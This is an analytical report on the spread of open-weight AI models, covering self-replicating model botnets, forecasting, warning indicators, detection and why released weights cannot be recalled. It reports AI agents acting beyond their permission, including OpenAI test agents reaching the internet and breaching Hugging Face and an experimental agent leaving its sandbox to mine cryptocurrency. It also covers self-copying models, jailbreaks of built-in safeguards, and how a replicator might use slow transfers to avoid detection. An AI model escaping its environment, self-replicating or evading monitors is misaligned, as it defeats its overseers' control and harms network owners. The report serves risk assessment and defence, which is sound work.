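Set-up times limit how fast such a system could grow. The smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a model running, and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours, according to Centrum.cz. At 0.39 tokens a second, 71 to 150 hours is enough for only about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, roughly the length of one or two novels, so the delay comes mostly from the hardware rather than the amount of work.

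Anthropic's estimate of a doubling time of days follows from figures like these. Suppose that each copy makes one attempt every 40 hours (about the middle of the smaller model's range), and that a fraction *p* of attempts succeed. The population then grows by a factor of 1 + *p* in each round, and its doubling time is

40 × ln 2 / ln(1 + *p*) hours.

The population doubles every 3.1 days at the 45% success rate of a model without notes, and every 1.9 days at the 84% rate of the best note-takers. The larger model takes about 110 hours per attempt, so its population would double every 8.6 days at the 45% rate. These figures leave out the time needed to find and enter new devices, and a split model needs a whole group of devices for every new copy.

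One copy becomes about 130,000 after 17 doublings. If nobody removed any copies and there were always enough vulnerable devices, that would take seven weeks at three days per doubling, or five months at nine. A conventional worm can spread much faster because it sends a small file and doesn't have to run a model. But according to The Korea Times, Anthropic points out that a slow system can keep growing as long as infected devices infect enough others.

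### What 133,000 slow copies could do

Anthropic estimates that a self-replicating model could reach about 133,000 copies, based on the Kimwolf botnet's two million devices and 15 boxes per copy. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts Kimwolf at more than 1.8 million devices, and 1.8 million would hold 120,000 copies. This difference matters much less than the assumption that a replicator could take over every suitable box, including those that criminals already control.

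Anthropic estimated that the fleet had no more computing power than about 40 H100 processors. At $2 per chip, renting 40 H100s would cost around $80 an hour. Five ordinary data-centre servers with eight H100s each would match the fleet. Even if its machines could work together perfectly, they would need about 80 years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations of a very large training run, so the population could not train a better successor from scratch.

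A botnet of this kind would have two million home internet connections, free of charge, and no operator for the police to arrest. Most of the harm botnets do requires connections rather than intelligence. Bailey's example in Engadget is Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers that flooded the internet company Dyn with traffic in 2016, taking Amazon, GitHub, PayPal and Reddit offline for many users. An AI-run botnet could do the same, and could also send spam or spread other malware.

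It could also do many small jobs at once. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce about 4.5 billion tokens a day, enough for millions of personal messages to potential fraud victims. TechRadar reports a suggestion that a worm could fund itself by selling its services on a freelancing site. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, one copy would earn about three cents a day, and all 133,000 would earn about $4,500.

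A copy running on TV boxes would do badly at long or urgent work. In AISI's short hacking tasks, models could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The copy would need 74 days to generate that many, although it could read text faster than it writes it. By then the target might have changed or an owner might have unplugged a box. Adding copies doesn't help with a task whose steps depend on one another, and thousands of copies of a weak model may all get stuck in the same place. Centrum.cz reports that Anthropic compared the population to simple organisms or a swarm of fruit flies, not to one superintelligent brain.

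These limits apply only to a replicator confined to cheap gadgets. Anthropic also described a powerful hacking model that breaks into data centres, and a system that uses stolen login details to run on commercial AI services. A model in a data centre could run hundreds of times faster than one on TV boxes, but it would need to get past much better defences. The experiments did not demonstrate this kind of spread. Newer cameras and conference equipment with built-in AI chips could also raise the limit for gadgets. The end-of-2026 date does not apply to any of these cases.

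### What the experts disagreed about

Amodei's warning is easy to confuse with the October forecast. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei published it on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay starts from an incident that summer, when OpenAI's internal agents got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, from Tom's Guide, reports possible damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

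The October study offers some support for the word "persistent", since a system spread over millions of boxes has no central off switch. It offers little support for the idea that such a system could take over the whole internet, because the fleet it describes is slow, weak and made up of the worst-protected devices. The kind of swarm Amodei feared would need a much stronger model running on much better hardware to break into well-defended machines quickly. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, had already reported experts' doubts that the scenario was feasible.

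Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the October study itself was oversold. He told Global News that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", and he found more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the paper. This is a fair judgement of the danger in October, and Anthropic's own caveats support it, but it doesn't apply to the forecast, which is about models that didn't exist yet. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, accepted that the conditions were controlled but still found it worrying that a worm could improvise ways into new devices.

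Bailey questioned whether "self-replicating" is the right word, because a classic worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, whereas Anthropic's machines each held a piece of a model. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to look more like a dropper, which is malware that gets a foothold on a device and then installs other code. Here, that code would be a small tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. If most devices hold only such a tool, defenders may be able to disable many of them by finding the smaller number of machines that run the model.

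Bailey also thinks that AI will mainly take over work that people already do. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but its makers had to adapt the code for each new type of chip. A model that did this by itself would make botnets easier to build but wouldn't give them new abilities. Bailey did not find Anthropic's demonstration of this compelling. The model installed itself on eight of nine hardware types, which is a respectable result, but this did not show that it could break into those machines.

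Canal was the only one of these experts to dispute the date, and did so mildly. Canal's date of summer 2027 is six to nine months later than Anthropic's estimate, but Canal acknowledged that Anthropic's staff probably know things about the frontier that outsiders don't. In the table of lags above, Canal's date corresponds to small models trailing the frontier by around 18 months. Canal attributed the recent pace of progress to laboratories using their own AI tools in research, which is also the best reason to think that progress might be faster than a historical trend suggests.

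Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to closed models. Freedom Bunker argues that alarming results about Chinese open-weight models help build a case for restricting their release, but concedes that the study's list of defences focuses on internet providers and insecure gadgets and includes no new rule for AI developers. Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine the trend line closely, but it doesn't show that the trend line is wrong. Daniel Freeman, a co-author of the study, wrote that such replicators are coming "whatever we do", whereas the study's forecast holds only if the trend continues.

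### The forecast in December 2026

In early December 2026, the forecast had a few weeks left to run. In the October results, models of up to 30 billion weights could perform many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence reliably. These results may understate what the best small models could do, because Qwen3.5-9B was already about seven months old when Anthropic published them.

If Anthropic had forecast only that "a small model will replicate by the end of 2026", the forecast would already have been true when it was made. In Palisade Research's May test, a model with 27 billion weights copied itself to another machine, though it needed an A100, a data-centre chip that costs thousands of dollars, rather than a TV box.

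Scoring Anthropic's forecast fairly would require running December's best small models through the same full-cycle test, with the small model itself directing the spread. Success would confirm the predicted ability, even if nobody had seen a replicator outside a laboratory. A lack of reports by 31 December would be weaker evidence against the forecast, because nobody might have tested an available model that was capable. Anthropic also predicted that small weight-based replicators would follow "soon after", but that prediction can't be scored because it has no deadline.

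## Signs that proliferation is under way

An indicator is an observable quantity or event that changes the estimated probability that proliferation is near or under way. Some indicators appear before a capability spreads. For example, a narrowing lag between closed and openly available models suggests that somebody will soon publish a model as good as today's closed ones. Others appear only once the spread has begun, such as an attack in which investigators find that a freely downloadable model was used. Early indicators give defenders time to prepare but may be false alarms. Later indicators are more conclusive but appear too late for prevention.

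Almost every indicator has a more ordinary explanation as well, and the table lists the main ones.

| Kind of spread | Indicator | Who can observe it | How early it appears | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | Narrowing lag | Testing institutes, researchers | Months before | Tuning to the tests; closed developers holding models back |
| By people | Falling price at fixed capability | Anyone who compares prices | Before or during | Price wars; cheaper chips |
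| By people | Downloads and derivative models | Hosting sites and, in part, the public | Hours to weeks after publication | Automated downloads; harmless uses |
| By people | Reported theft of weights | The developer, intelligence agencies | Long after, if ever | False claims by sellers |
| By people | Use in attacks | Victims, security companies, AI providers | Weeks or months after | Ordinary automated attacks; fuller reporting |
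| Self-replication | Success at the full copying cycle in tests | Testing institutes, researchers | Months before | Easy targets; help from the testers |
| Self-replication | Stolen accounts with AI providers | Providers, account holders | From the first copies | Resale of access; distillation |
| Self-replication | Multi-gigabyte transfers to newly infected devices | Network operators, internet providers | While each copy is being made | Updates, films, backups |
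| Self-replication | Unexplained computing use | Machine owners, cloud companies | Once a copy is running | Cryptocurrency mining; faulty software |
| Self-replication | Unusual traffic between machines | Internet providers | Once several devices are infected | Ordinary botnets; file sharing; games |

### Models in circulation

The first visible sign of a published model's spread is usually its download count on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, but the count is a poor measure of how many people have the model. A company that keeps starting new servers may download the same file thousands of times, while a user who downloads it once can share it with any number of others without adding to the count.

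Derivative models, which other people make by modifying the original, are more informative because somebody had to work with the weights to produce them. The kind of modification matters. A compressed version can run on more machines, and a version retrained not to refuse requests removes whatever protection the refusals gave. For forecasting whether a capable model will spread to TV boxes, one heavily compressed version matters more than many versions retrained to write better poetry.

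The lag gives earlier warning, but because it differs so much between tests, only a change on the same test means much.

The price of a fixed capability can fall while the lag stays the same. In AISI's July tests, short hacking tasks cost about 45 times as much with Opus 4.5 as with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. After a fall of that size, many more people can afford to misuse the capability. But companies sometimes sell below cost to win customers, and a price cut on a closed model doesn't give anyone its weights. The price that several competing hosts charge for the same open-weight model is a better guide, since they are unlikely to all sell at a loss for long.

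A confirmed theft would be the most direct evidence that a closed model had left its developer's control, but confirmation might come years late or never, because the developer may not notice the theft or may not disclose it. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets now sell custom models, AI-powered hacking services and models with bypassed safeguards. Sellers' claims are little help, because a seller who advertises a secret frontier model could have stolen it, but could equally be offering a modified open-weight model under a new name.

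### AI in ordinary cyberattacks

The clearest signs so far come from cybercrime. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about programs it calls agentic offensive frameworks. Security testers built these so that AI agents could probe a client's network for weaknesses, and criminals now use them on networks without the owners' consent. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the NCSC found attackers combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to a closed model's programming interface.

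The NCSC has fairly good evidence that AI was involved. The attacks follow a recognisable pattern. An agent finds weaknesses and tries to exploit everything the target has on the internet in quick succession, which leaves a lot of activity in the logs. A conventional scanning program can look similar, but it doesn't adapt the way an agent does.

The NCSC's finding is harder to interpret as evidence of proliferation because it covers both attackers who use open-weight models and those who buy resold access. An attacker can keep an open-weight model for good but loses resold access when the developer closes the account, so not all of the rise reflects the spread of weights. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, also quotes the agency's view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attacks changed in speed, persistence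 and cost, as one would expect when an existing capability becomes cheap and widely available.

Individual cases can be stronger evidence than totals. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a common type of database flaw. Loui knew how rudimentary the instructions were, so CrowdStrike had presumably seen them, and hardly any evidence of AI use is more direct. The company is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui said that older models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, worked well enough for many of these groups.

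Such attribution may get harder. Other analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, which makes a group harder to recognise by its tools.

Counting the machines that run attack frameworks could give an earlier sign of proliferation than counting victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running these frameworks on 8,105 machines. Some of these must belong to legitimate testers, and a framework can use a closed model as easily as an open one. A single count is therefore weak evidence of proliferation, but a rapid rise in later counts would be a warning.

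AI developers can also watch for misuse by their own customers. Anthropic found that the hacking techniques users asked about distinguished the most dangerous users from the rest. It expects this sign to weaken as more attackers ask about the same techniques, and expects the software attackers build around the model to become the better clue. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. A fall in detected misuse at a closed provider could therefore mean either that misuse has fallen or that attackers have moved to models nobody monitors.

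People also blame AI for things it didn't do. When outages hit Microsoft's services, banks and US air traffic control in November, many suspected AI. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes them instead to organisations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI-assisted attackers.

### Japan's 830 breach reports

The most striking figures come from Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month until June, then 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, excluding reports from financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, gives a figure of 830 for the first 16 days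 of October. The daily rate therefore rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October.

The number of attacks may have risen less than the commission's count of reports, because *Double Trouble* notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of the companies that use it. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (2026) describes a ransomware attack, disclosed on 7 October, that disabled services for 495 corporate and municipal clients of IDC Frontier, a cloud company owned by SoftBank. If 400 (an invented figure) of the 830 reports came from one such attack, the other 430 would amount to 27 a day, or 2.7 times September's rate rather than five times.

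Japan's MM Research Institute separately counted 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September, which is consistent with a smaller rise. TRT Haber's *Financial Times: Japon şirketlerine yönelik veri ihlalleri artış gösteriyor* relays these figures from the Financial Times. The two counts probably differ in other ways too, but both rose steeply, so it is fairly safe to conclude that attacks increased.

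How much AI contributed is much less certain. Mihoko Matsubara, head of cybersecurity strategy at the telecommunications company NTT, said in mid-October that nobody had yet confirmed the use of AI in the Japanese attacks. In ABC Color's *Una ola de ciberataques en Japón filtra millones de datos* (2026), Matsubara added that its use would not be surprising, because AI is already an integral part of offensive hacking. Harumichi Yuasa of Meiji University told The Straits Times only that recent incidents "appear to involve" advanced AI. The evidence from South Korea is more specific. A CrowdStrike report on intrusions at banks and financial companies there, mentioned by ABC Color, suggests that a Chinese-speaking attacker may have used ARTEX, the framework the NCSC considers the most prominent.

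Something particular to Japan probably explains part of the surge in reported cases. Criminals everywhere can get the same cheap models, so if these were the only cause, other rich countries should have seen a similar jump. But according to David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, Japan went from about half the American rate of reported cases between January and September to 43% above it in October. The local cause may be a campaign by one group, dependence on a few cloud companies, or more thorough reporting after a new cyber defence law took effect at the start of October. Local causes are unlikely to explain the whole surge, since the NCSC saw attacks rise in Britain over the same period.

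### Traces of a self-replicating system

There is no comparable record for self-replication, because nobody has publicly reported an AI system spreading by itself outside an experiment. The signs to look for therefore come from laboratory results and from what a system would have to do to spread.

The earliest sign would be a small open-weight model completing the whole copying cycle in a test, especially against well-defended targets. Closed models have recently become much better at breaking into such targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although it had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that this is no evidence that a model could evade a capable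 security team. A model that breaks in might still be easy to spot, at least on a monitored network.

An obvious sign of a spreading system would be a transfer of several gigabytes to a newly infected device. TechRadar lists this among the network signs that Anthropic expects, along with traffic between machines that don't normally communicate. The direction of a transfer is more revealing than its size. A TV box normally receives far more data than it sends, so a 4-gigabyte upload to another household would be unusual.

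Anthropic believes that defenders benefit because a replicator has to choose between stealth and speed. How much speed it loses by being stealthy depends on the model's size. Sending a 4-gigabyte file takes 27 minutes at 20 megabits a second and about nine hours at 1 megabit a second, which is much harder to notice. If the rest of each attempt takes 40 hours and 45% of attempts succeed, the slower transfer lengthens the doubling time only from about 3.1 days to 3.8. The 119-gigabyte file of Qwen3.5-122B would take 11 days to send at the slower rate. Large transfers are therefore a good sign that a large model is spreading, but a small model could use slow transfers to avoid notice with little loss of speed.

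If a model were split among many devices, an internet provider might notice TV boxes in different towns constantly communicating with each other. But ordinary botnets, file-sharing programs and some games also connect household devices directly. And if the boxes used several providers, no single provider would see the whole group.

Owners of more powerful machines might notice unexplained computing use, such as a graphics chip that is busy all night or a sudden jump in a cloud bill. The usual cause is a criminal using the machine to mine cryptocurrency. An AI agent can also mine cryptocurrency without replicating. In a December 2025 study mentioned by Live Science, scientists linked with Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and done so without permission.

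If a replicator used stolen logins to run on a commercial AI service, the provider would be best placed to catch it, because the stolen accounts would suddenly send requests from new places and at all hours. Resellers and distillers cause the same pattern, so to identify a replicator the provider would have to find requests to set up more agents with more stolen logins. A system that runs its own copy of an open-weight model needs no account, so no AI provider would see it.

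### Why most alerts would be wrong

Because all these signs have ordinary causes, even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms while infections were rare. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of infected machines, misfires on 1% of healthy ones, and that 1 machine in 1,000 is infected. Among 100,000 machines, 100 are infected and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy machines. The chance that an alert is right is

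90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8%.

The detector's alerts are least reliable at the start of an outbreak, when a warning would be most useful. If 1 machine in 100,000 is infected, about 1 alert in 1,100 is correct. When 1 machine in 100 is infected, nearly half the alerts are correct, but the outbreak is a thousand times as large.

One remedy is to wait for a second sign. In the original example, if another detector is just as accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, a machine that both flag is infected 89% of the time. But the errors are often related. A big software update, for instance, could cause both a large transfer and heavy computing use, so the second alert would add little evidence of infection.

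Defenders can also look for signs that healthy machines almost never produce. The NCSC recommends placing decoys, such as fake login details, where no legitimate user would go. Suppose a decoy catches only 30% of infected machines but misfires on just 1 healthy machine in 100,000. If 1 machine in 1,000 is infected, about 97% of the decoy's alerts will be correct. An alert doesn't show whether the intruder is a person or an AI system, so someone still has to investigate.

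An internet provider can also look for signs of spread in the total number of alerts, without knowing which ones are correct. With no infections, the first detector would flag about 1,000 of the 100,000 machines. With 100 infections it would flag about 1,089, a difference that is easy to miss. But if infections doubled every three days, the total would reach about 1,178 after three days and 1,356 after six. False alarms can also jump when a manufacturer updates its devices, but they seldom keep accelerating for weeks.

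### Detection delays in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stolen credentials, commands run on Hugging Face's servers and copied data, but no copying of the models' weights to outside machines, so this was not self-replication. The case is useful to forecasters because the two companies published enough dates to measure how long detection took.

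| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission | About 6 weeks before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 14 days before |
| 11 July | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 days after |
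| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public | 10 days after |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports the June alert and quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Whether the staff on call that day made a poor decision depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The handling of the May observation looks worse. One team had seen the agents communicating, but OpenAI says the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. Two signs together can be much stronger evidence than either alone, but the same people need to know about both to recognize this.

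Hugging Face, the victim, was quicker than OpenAI to detect the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company detected it earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools, and that an autonomous agent system carried it out from start to finish. Hugging Face could not tell whose system it was. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company had not determined which model was responsible, or even whether the model was open-weight or hosted by a company. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it was OpenAI that identified the model.

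Hugging Face found out which model was behind the attack partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login details that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI could investigate because it had records of what its models had done. If a stranger had run the agents on an open-weight model, no developer would have had such records, and Hugging Face might never have identified the model.

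OpenAI discovered nine days after the breach that its own agents were responsible. In that time, a self-replicating system whose population doubled every three days would have grown eightfold.

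## Why released model weights cannot be called back, and what can still be limited

When OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it could stop them because it was running the models itself. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this, however early it is warned. Hosting sites can make the model harder to find, and cloud companies can limit the scale at which people run it, but nobody can make sure every copy is deleted.

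### Where the copies go

A published model usually starts as files on a hosting site. Companies can download it to their own servers, cloud providers can add it to the models they offer, and individuals can save it on private disks, all without telling the developer.

Some people also share models by torrent, where everyone who has a file passes pieces of it directly to others, without a central server. Pirate Face, a website that indexes torrents of open-weight models, advertises links that "can never be taken down", but a torrent stops working if the people online don't have all the pieces between them. That could easily happen with an obscure model of a terabyte or more, but is unlikely with a popular one.

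Users soon modify a released model. They compress it, merge it with another or retrain it for a particular task, and some remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Modification also makes copies harder to trace. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash.

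### What the developer loses

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer has none of the powers over a downloaded copy of a model that it has over a model on its own servers.

| Control | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can see requests and investigate abuse | Only whoever runs the copy can see requests |
| User bans | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
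| Updates to safeguards | The developer can change the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a fix, but holders may ignore it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can turn the service off | The developer can delete only its own files |

Zhipu can ban a customer from its GLM service, but the customer can then download the same model and keep using it. Users with no bad intentions can also miss updates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies building products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and the developer cannot guarantee that they will adopt a fix.

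The safeguards that remain are those trained into the weights, and they are weak. In AISI's July hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but part of the difference is unavoidable, because a closed developer can screen requests with separate software that anyone running downloaded weights can leave out.

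### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose that *N* people hold a copy and that each deletes it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. With 10,000 holders who are each 99.9% likely to delete, it is

0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. On average ten copies would survive, and one is enough, because its holder can upload it again. To give a recall even a 50% chance of success, each holder would have to be about 99.993% likely to delete.

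| Holders | Chance that no copy survives if each is 99.9% likely to delete |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

A recall is therefore realistic only while very few people have the weights. Even these figures are best cases, because for any average compliance rate, the chance of complete deletion is highest when all holders are equally likely to delete. Suppose instead that 9,990 of the 10,000 holders are certain to delete their copies and the other ten are determined archivists, each with a 10% chance of doing so. The average is slightly higher, at 99.91%, but the chance that no copy survives falls to 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 10 billion.

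The formula also assumes that holders act independently. If a court order or a public scare led them all to act alike, a recall would be more likely than the formula implies. But the holders of a popular model live under many legal systems, and most are anonymous.

### Past withdrawals

A developer can take a closed model offline within a day. In June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, the company received the directive on a Friday afternoon and took both models offline the same day. The withdrawal was also reversible, and the company hoped to restore the models soon.

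Attempts to withdraw or contain open-weight models have had very different results. In one case, users leaked LLaMA in 2023, and Meta's terms for approved researchers no longer kept anyone out. Meta then published the weights of later Llama models itself.

In August 2024, Runway removed its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, as the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai noted on Hugging Face. This broke some software that looked for settings there. On 30 August another user, dn6, explained that people with a saved copy could keep using it and everyone else could switch to another copy. An archive page by ZXC172 points to a copy whose hash matches the original's.

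It's harder to tell whether people used the model less. An early Hugging Face listing of the main community copy shows a figure of 3.77 million, apparently monthly downloads, and a later listing shows 2.36 million, a fall of 37%. The count for a companion model that fills in missing parts of pictures fell by 86%, from 3.31 million to 476,000. Both listings date from after Runway removed the model, so they can't show what effect the removal had. The decline is more likely due to the model's age, since ZXC172 describes the model as several generations out of date. The model was still getting millions of downloads after its publisher had withdrawn it.

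A larger withdrawal followed in 2025. In May, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced that it would ban models made to depict real people. Users had used many of these models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* cites research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models. Users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The advance notice had given people time to organise an archive and write software that moved models in batches.

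The re-uploaded models were hard to find because they had names such as "Test model", and a visitor needed a separate website to work out what each one depicted. The ban probably reduced casual use, though nobody seems to have measured this. It did little to stop people who were willing to look for the archive.

In the most recent case, in early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader was still offering an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and, to users who accepted certain conditions, another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

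### Who can run a surviving copy

Copies of a model may survive on thousands of disks even if few of the people who have them can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 18 of them. At $2 per chip per hour, 18 chips cost $36 an hour.

Many people could afford to run one copy of a large model for an afternoon. Running one copy all year would cost about $315,000, and running 1,000 copies at once would take 18,000 chips and cost $36,000 an hour. Very few customers could rent that many chips, and a cloud company would know who they were. The need for hardware therefore does little to stop a determined person from using a large model, but it greatly limits how much work that person can get out of it.

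In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on hardware. They argue that running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Zhipu, which publishes such models, co-developed the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework itself, however, gives a reason to doubt this argument, since one capable team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download.

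Most people use large models through a company that hosts them, and that company can stop at any time. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) listed 18 models and variants that the company would stop serving on 30 May, including several versions of Llama and Mistral. Requests for Kimi K2.5 would go automatically to the newer and more expensive K2.6. Cloudflare was making room for newer models, not acting for safety reasons. For a customer without hardware, the effect was much the same as a withdrawal, although existing copies of the weights were unaffected.

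Once the developer no longer controls access to a model, it falls to hosting sites and cloud providers to check customers' identities and monitor their use. Tse and colleagues regard this as the main remaining means of control. Enforcement has been patchy. The non-profit AI Forensics found that only 3% of the apps it examined on Hugging Face checked their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. A company that rents out bare chips may not know which model a customer is running.

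Licences and liability affect law-abiding organisations most. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under the MIT License, which allows unrestricted commercial use without registration. A stricter licence could forbid particular uses, but an anonymous criminal would ignore it, and such restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, anyone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks takes on the duties of its provider, but it is still unsettled who is responsible when a modified model causes harm. If courts or legislators made hosts liable, large hosts would have a strong reason to refuse dangerous models, but the change would have little effect on people running private copies.

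### Measures taken before release

Developers can release a model in stages, which lets them cancel the release at any point before they publish the weights. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights last.

The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts and how people use it. Axios reported that Zhipu would use its two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, but Fasano and colleagues still got past them easily. Two weeks is also too short for most organisations to repair their software. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders nearly five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and the selected organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities through the programme. After a vulnerability is found, somebody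 still has to write a fix and every owner has to install it.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, proposes an extra stage in which customers can retrain a model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. Customers get much of the flexibility of an open-weight model, and the company can still monitor them and revoke their access. The company acknowledges that this allows more misuse than an ordinary service does, and says that the stages need not end with publishing the weights.

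Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines assumed that somebody would remove their safeguards, so it retrained copies to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear topics. The copies did about as well as other open-weight models, and the company concluded that publication would add no material risk.

This test compares each release only with what is already public, so small increases in danger can add up. If each release could be a hypothetical 5% more dangerous than the last without anyone objecting, the danger would double after 15 releases. Tse and colleagues warn of the same problem and advise developers to review the cumulative trend. They also recommend setting a lower limit on dangerous capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because no later control can make up for a mistake.

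Their framework leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The Palisade and Toronto tests are at least some evidence that it does, because all the models that copied themselves in those tests were open-weight.

The most durable technical measure is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Safeguards added after training suppress what the model has already learned, and further training can bring it back. Filtering the data avoids this problem because the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. According to Tse and colleagues, this and similar studies found that models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining far better than models with safeguards added later, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks.

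Filtering has limits too. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. Researchers also can't yet reliably tell which training documents produce which abilities. Thinking Machines expects filtering to work best in biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model would struggle to infer. Even there, a sufficiently capable model might work out some of what is missing.

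Hacking is probably harder to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming skill, but a developer can still choose not to train for it. Without Zhipu's extra hacking practice, GLM-5.3 would presumably have been less dangerous, though also less useful to defenders.

Other researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining. Some try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but their methods have tended to hide it rather than erase it. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods. Newer designs keep selected abilities in separate modules that the developer can withhold at release, but so far this works only at small scale. Encryption that would let only authorised users run or modify a model is also untested on frontier models.

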